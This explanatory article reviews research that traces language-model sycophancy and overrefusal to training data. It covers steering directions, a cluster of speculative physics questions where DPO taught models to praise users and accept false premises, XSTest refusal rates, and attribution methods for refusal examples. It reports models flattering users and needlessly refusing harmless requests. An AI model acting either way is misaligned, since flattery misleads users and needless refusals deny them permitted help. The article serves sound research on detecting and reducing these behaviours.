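The datasets with the highest scores don't look especially sycophantic. OLMo 3's top four are two collections of mathematics problems, one of Python exercises, and FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. In a typical example from the top dataset, a farmer doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own, and the response calculates the percentage change. SmolLM3's top dataset consists of summaries, including one in which someone called Michael is pleased with a project and agrees to regular meetings.

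Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring texts often contain named people and positive words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", while low-scoring texts are drier. The direction may therefore partly measure a warm tone. An auditor could check this by scoring two sets of replies to the same prompts, one warm but candid and the other cold but deferential. If the warm replies scored higher, the ranking would be weak evidence of sycophancy.

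The direction also seems to represent agreement more literally. Many of the multiple-choice questions ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement. Strong steering along the direction made the model favour "Agree" even when "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer because the user disagreed with the statement. In SmolLM3, strong steering either along or against the direction made the sycophantic answer less likely overall.

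Steering worked better on open-ended prompts, but not for every model. Yang and colleagues used 20 prompts, such as a request to confirm that blood is blue inside the body, and had an LLM judge score the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised the average score by 26.5 points in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3, well within the margin of error. Subtracting it lowered OLMo 3's score by 11 points, so the direction has some connection to the behaviour. Adding it at a different layer raised its score by 7.2 points, but they did not use that layer to score the data.

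Their way of reading the activations could also introduce error. They built the direction from a single answer letter but applied it to the average activation over a whole response. Responses of one or two tokens received extreme scores, which explains some of FLAN's high scores. The direction could also easily miss data that teaches emotional validation, because it comes from questions about opinions, and Jain and colleagues found that different kinds of sycophancy have different directions.

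For Tülu 3, the dataset ranking depended heavily on which checkpoint the researchers used. Rankings from the base and final checkpoints, each scored with its own direction, had a correlation of only 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3. This instability makes the Tülu 3 ranking a poor guide to which datasets to remove. The OLMo 3 ranking is more stable, but that doesn't show that the directions measure sycophancy.

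### Does SFT's larger volume matter?

One argument is that if SFT and preference data are about equally sycophantic, the stage with many more examples should have more influence. For OLMo 3, multiplying each stage's average score by its number of examples gives SFT about 13 times the total of preference training, but this ratio depends on where the scores' zero point is. If zero were 0.05 higher, SFT would have only about twice the total. SFT also has many more texts with unusually high scores. That count doesn't depend on the zero point, but using it as evidence assumes that a high score means sycophancy.

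Preference training also uses only the difference between two responses, so the average score of the chosen responses is the wrong figure to compare with SFT. The more relevant figures, in the last column of the table, show that chosen responses scored above rejected ones in all three families, which supports the usual account.

Even that difference did not predict how preference training would affect sycophancy. It was positive for SmolLM3, but training lowered two of that model's sycophancy scores and left the third unchanged. Either the direction measures something other than sycophancy, or the average difference was too small to determine what the model learned. For OLMo 3, the median difference was zero, so a minority of the pairs may account for most of the average.

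The SFT scores have a similar problem, because Yang and colleagues did not subtract the model's own response to each prompt. A dataset full of friendly answers could score highly without making an already friendly model any friendlier.

SFT and preference training are also not independent. Models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so a model can learn a habit from SFT that began in another model's preference training. Google DeepMind's experiments make this plausible, because models tended to pick up the traits of whichever model had written the responses they were trained on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but developers don't publish enough about the models that wrote the data for anyone to test it.

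A first check on human preferences used the direction to score pairs of replies written by Reddit users. The reply that users preferred scored higher in only 52% to 53% of pairs, a very weak preference for whatever the direction measures. However, Reddit votes may differ from the judgments of people rating answers to their own questions.

A retraining test would be much more informative. Someone could remove the highest-scoring datasets from OLMo 3's SFT data, repeat both SFT and DPO, and compare the result with that of removing the same amount of data at random. They could also keep the SFT data unchanged and remove the preference pairs with the largest differences. The closest existing test is by Rosser and Lee, who deleted the SFT examples that seemed most likely to teach OLMo 3 to validate users' feelings. In their main experiment, this worked no better than random deletion.

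### Praise for confused physics

An average over a whole training stage can also miss sycophancy that appears only with a particular kind of question. Goodfire expected DPO on the OLMo 3 preference data to make models more sycophantic overall, but general tests showed almost no change. When Bhalla and colleagues grouped the data by the features active in the prompts, however, they found a cluster of speculative physics questions whose preference pairs seemed to reward sycophancy.

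These questions sound profound but are confused or meaningless. The researchers' model answered them neutrally and factually before DPO, but afterwards it praised the user and tended to accept the premise instead of correcting it. The researchers wrote new prompts based on the cluster and had GPT-5.5 score the praise in the answers from 1 to 7, and the scores rose after DPO. In this case the preference stage did increase sycophancy, and the increase could be foreseen from the data before training.

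General benchmarks barely registered the change because so few of their prompts would reveal it. Suppose three of a benchmark's 3,000 prompts are confused questions about physics. If the model went from never praising the user on those three to always doing so, its overall score would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. The auditor has to know about the cluster to write a test that would detect the change.

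Finding the cluster did not lead to a reliable repair. The best intervention Bhalla and colleagues tried reduced average praise, but not by a statistically significant amount. They also used reward shaping to penalise sycophancy in general. A stronger penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before DPO. Even stronger penalties reduced the model's general ability without making it less sycophantic.

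A likely reason is that the penalty depends on how much the chosen and rejected responses differ in sycophancy. If they are equally sycophantic in most pairs, the penalty is close to zero however strong the developer makes it. Bhalla and colleagues found few clearly sycophantic responses outside the physics cluster, even with a sycophancy probe. By contrast, they easily made the model more playful with the same technique, which they attribute to a clearer signal for that trait in the data.

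This explanation also fits the finding that much of the sycophancy predated preference training, since removing a bias from the preference data can't undo what the model learned earlier. To test it, a developer could add pairs on many subjects in which a candid answer is preferred to a flattering one, then apply the same penalty. If sycophancy fell below its level before DPO, the earlier failure was probably due to a lack of suitable pairs. The developer would also need a run with the new pairs but no penalty, because the pairs might be enough on their own.

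## Which training data makes a model refuse too much?

A refusal is a fault only if the request was harmless, whereas flattery is a fault in almost any answer. For example, a model should refuse to explain how to kill a person, but not how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). An auditor who ranks training examples by how strongly they express refusal will find both justified and unjustified refusals near the top of the list.

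The average refusal score for a whole dataset also can't show whether the data teaches a model to refuse the right requests. Suppose half of a set of preference pairs are about harming people and half are about stopping computer programs. If the refusal is preferred in 90% of the pairs about people and 10% of the pairs about programs, training on the data would teach the model the right distinction. Swapping those percentages would teach it the reverse, but the overall score would be the same because the refusal would still be preferred in half of all pairs.

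Grouping the pairs by prompt distinguishes these datasets, and Bhalla and colleagues give overrefusal as a reason to group them this way. The groups have to be based on the harm in a request rather than its wording, since a group of every prompt containing "kill" would again mix harmful and harmless requests. Tsatsos's probes showed that activations only partly separate harm from wording, so someone still has to read examples from each group.

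### How XSTest measures overrefusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also uses pairs of similar prompts. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as "killing time", while others mention violence in a video game, ask what a crime is, or request a fictional character's password. The researchers then changed each prompt as little as they could to make it unsafe. There are only 200 unsafe prompts because some are paired with two safe ones.

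People classify each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time. The table shows the original results for the safe prompts.

| Model | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
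| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut its full refusals by more than half without any change to the training data. Although the model is long out of date, an auditor should still check whether needless refusals persist without the system prompt before searching the data for their cause.

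Röttger and colleagues blame the refusals on models being too sensitive to particular words. That can't fully explain them, because Llama 2 mostly recognised when a prompt was about a game or a sport and still refused. With its original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts of this type.

Some evaluations report a single accuracy figure for all 450 prompts. A model that refuses everything would score 44% and one that answers everything would score 56%, so a middling score could reflect either too many refusals or too few. An auditor needs separate refusal rates for the safe and unsafe prompts.

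### Justified refusals can teach needless ones

Early work focused more on how much safety data a model needs than on which examples make it overcautious. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that if about 5% of the SFT examples are refusals, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026). They also found that safety data can make models refuse harmless requests. A small part of a dataset can evidently have a large effect on refusals, but these findings don't identify which refusals in the training data cause the overcaution.

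*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help retrieving documents from one legally. They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, on a mixture in which refusals had 20% of the weight. Its refusal rate on the harmless prompts rose from 4% to 71%. The rate after training was only 45% on prompts that GPT-4o had rewritten to be much less like the originals.

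The model's activations showed a similar pattern. In a test on Llama 2, activations on harmless questions were closer to those on the cleaned-up prompts when the model refused the question than when it answered. An auditor could therefore take a needlessly refused prompt and search the training data for prompts with the most similar activations. Text embeddings might find the same prompts, but the researchers did not compare the two methods. They also trained this model only on refusals, so it refused far more than an ordinary assistant would.

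To reduce the needless refusals, they added examples of helpful answers to harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The table compares 248 of these examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The figures are for Llama 3, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Before training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless questions (Koala) | 5% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
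| Refusals of school mathematics problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples worked much better, though they left refusals of harmful requests slightly weaker. But the general examples are a weak baseline, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems has learned something far cruder than the wording of a few harmful prompts. The model also refused more after training with the matched examples than it did before training, although the paper's text states that it refused less.

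An auditor who searches the data for needless refusals may therefore find none. The examples that cause the over-refusal may all be justified refusals, and deleting them would weaken the model's safeguards. Adding examples that answer harmless requests with similar wording helps the model learn which requests to refuse.

### Tracing refusals to individual examples

A more direct approach estimates how each refusal in the data affects the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) did this for 200 SFT examples and Llama 3.2 3B. Half the examples refuse requests from a safety dataset, and the other half answer ordinary requests.

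They begin with a simple formula for when the model refuses. Let X be a table of how active 75 SAE features are on several thousand test prompts, and let Y be the log-probability that the model starts its reply to each prompt with "I can't". A ridge regression gives each feature a weight:

W = U⁻¹ XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI

The constant λ keeps the weights from growing too large. For each training example, the researchers then take a single training step on that example alone and measure how the feature activity and the log-probabilities change. Calling these changes ΔX and ΔY, the weights change by about

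ΔW ≈ U⁻¹ ( ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU · W )

where ΔU is the change in U that follows from ΔX. The result shows which features an example ties more closely to refusing. For example, one training response refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. It strengthened the link between refusing and a feature for violent scenes, as intended, but it did the same for features that respond to trivia questions and everyday editing requests. This kind of spill-over is just what an auditor of overrefusal would want to find.

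However, the regression predicts Llama's refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions were 69.6% accurate, while always guessing that Llama would comply was 68% accurate. An example's effect on the weights may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on Llama.

The overall score for an example is also hard to interpret. Habibi and colleagues calculate it as

score = Σ ΔW_j · W_j

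which is positive when the example strengthens the existing weights, whichever way they point. Many of the largest weights are negative, because the model often complied with the harmful requests that activate those features. Suppose a feature has a weight of −3, and an example teaches the model to refuse such requests, raising the weight by 0.5. The example gets −1.5 for this feature. Habibi and colleagues treat a negative score as a push towards compliance, so an example that corrects a weakness can look like one that causes it.

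They used the score to flag 86 of the 200 examples for removal. Separately, two of them reviewed 48 refusals with unexpected scores and picked out 34 that had not moved any relevant feature in the right direction. They retrained the model without each set, and an LLM judge graded its replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The refusal counts in the table are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

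| Training data | Share of examples that refuse | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 50% | 97 | 38 |
| Without the 86 flagged by score | 46% | 96 | 36 |
| Without the 34 picked by reviewers | 40% | 96 | 28 |

Training on only 200 examples made needless refusals more than nine times as common. Removing the 34 refusals reduced needless refusals from 38 to 28 and hardly affected refusals of harmful requests. But needless refusals fell along with the share of refusals in the data, so removing any 34 refusals might have worked as well. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a random-removal control. They also trained each version only once, and the prompts they used to select examples overlapped with those they used for testing.

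### Refusals before and after preference training

Bhalla and colleagues studied refusals in full-size training runs. They trained three models on Dolci (the Olmo 3 preference data) and a fourth on the 337,000 preference pairs for Tulu 3 70B. To find the pairs that affect refusals, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones, then scored each response by its highest projection onto the resulting direction.

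The scores had two main uses. Filtering deleted the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response most clearly refuses and the chosen one complies. Reward shaping kept all the pairs but changed the DPO formula to favour refusals. Each cell in the table shows the average rate of harmful responses on several benchmarks of harmful requests, followed by the share of harmless requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark that the model did not fulfil. Lower is better for both.

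| Model | After SFT | After DPO | DPO on filtered data | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 11.2% | 21.7% / 1.2% | 15.6% / 4.0% | 4.0% / 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% / 10.4% | 13.2% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 6.8% | 1.4% / 19.6% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 10.0% | 14.3% / 0% | 5.1% / 2.4% | 3.4% / 3.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 11.6% | 19.7% / 2.4% | 5.0% / 6.0% | 0.3% / 14.4% |

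Ordinary DPO made all four models refuse less, whether or not the request was harmful. The preference pairs mostly reduce excessive refusal, so the data that causes it in these models is more likely to be in the SFT stage or an earlier one.

Bhalla and colleagues, who also tested overrefusal on XSTest, conclude that reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing needless ones. The WildJailbreak figures don't support the claim about needless refusals. With reward shaping, all four models refused more harmless requests than after ordinary DPO, and three refused more than before DPO. The table shows the settings the researchers list as best, and a weaker setting might have given a better balance.

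Filtering looks like the better compromise on these measures. In every model, it brought harmful responses down to their post-SFT rate or lower and kept needless refusals below their post-SFT rate. The researchers report no comparison with random deletion, but deleting a random 5% of the pairs would be very unlikely to cut Tulu 3's harmful responses from 19.7% to 5%. The drop is strong evidence that deleting data can restore refusals, even though deletion mostly failed for the narrower behaviours that Bhalla and colleagues studied.

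Needless refusals were still more common than after ordinary DPO. A likely reason is that neither method checks whether the request was harmful. If the rejected response refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, for example, training on the pair discourages needless refusals, but the filter may delete the pair along with those that reward dangerous instructions. Filtering only within clusters of harmful prompts might have avoided this, but the researchers did not report testing it.

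A version of activation steering avoided the trade-off in Tulu 3. During training, the researchers added the refusal direction to the model's activations on the rejected responses. Because the added direction already accounted for the refusals in those responses, training did less to push the model away from refusing. Harmful responses fell from 19.7% to 8.8%, and needless refusals fell from 2.4% to 1.2%. The detailed results include this version only for Tulu 3, so it may not work as well in other models. The researchers also tried steering the chosen responses away from refusal, so that training would have to push the model towards it. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less effect on the model, so an auditor who reuses an old direction to check a repaired model could get a misleading result.

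### The other end of Goodfire's ranking

Some preference pairs reward needless refusals. Goodfire ranked the OLMo 2 pairs by how strongly they reward complying with harmful requests, so the pairs at the bottom reward declining. The chosen responses in the five lowest pairs decline to write a sarcastic critique of a children's programme, a police scene with a cross-dressing character, a role-play as an absurdly wealthy woman, exaggerated insults in a fantasy world, and a sexually explicit story. Many developers would want the model to decline the explicit story, but the critique and the police scene seem harmless.

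Deleting pairs from the top of the ranking barely affected XSTest scores. Retraining the model without the pairs at the bottom would test more directly what causes overrefusal, but nobody has done this. Deleting all of those bottom pairs would be risky because they probably include many justified refusals.

A better experiment would sort the lowest-ranked pairs by whether the request is harmful, swap the labels only where the request is harmless, and compare the result with swapping the same number of random pairs. Goodfire's direction comes from harmful requests with formatting instructions. An auditor studying overrefusal could also build a more suitable direction from needless refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless prompts.

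### Why refusals may be easier to trace than other traits

Refusals have a recognisable form, while flattery can take almost any. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals by Habibi and colleagues' model. Refusing also seems to depend heavily on a single direction in the activations. The model no longer refused any of the 16 harmful test prompts when that direction was removed at one layer, and it refused 15 of 16 harmless ones when the direction was added.

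The training data also makes refusals easier to find. In many preference pairs, one response refuses and the other complies, so the difference vector is large and consistent. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a small share of the examples can teach most of the behaviour. This may help explain why refusal was the main exception to Rosser and Lee's failed deletions.

The same benefit doesn't extend to overrefusal, because even an excellent refusal detector can't distinguish a needless refusal from a justified one worded the same way.

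### Who decides which refusals are excessive?

Three of XSTest's authors judged the models' responses. Two of them labelled each response, and they agreed on 94% to 98% of the responses, depending on the model, partly because they had written the safe prompts to be clearly safe. Real training data has many more borderline cases, and preference datasets already differ in whether they reward refusals.

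The rules for scoring a refusal involve judgment too. XSTest includes questions about fictional people's private details, and GPT-4 fully refused 52% of them. If a model declines to give the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, XSTest counts the reply as a refusal when the model declines on privacy grounds, but as compliance when it declines because she is fictional, since the question has no sensible answer. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* detects refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which could give both replies the same score.

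Some of the refusals that Habibi and colleagues treat as justified are also debatable. Besides the warthog story, their safety data includes refusals to compare the advantages of different penis shapes and to identify reasons why someone might not speak English. Another auditor could reasonably call these overrefusals. In that case, a model that refuses such questions after training would have learned to do so from the data.

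Whether a model should refuse a request also depends on what the model is for. Röttger and colleagues say only that models should refuse the unsafe prompts in most applications, and a tutor for children needs different limits from a tool for crime novelists. An auditor can ask the people responsible for the application to label borderline requests, then report refusals of those requests separately from refusals of clearly harmless ones. If a repair changes only how the model responds to borderline requests, whether it counts as an improvement depends on whose labels the auditor used.
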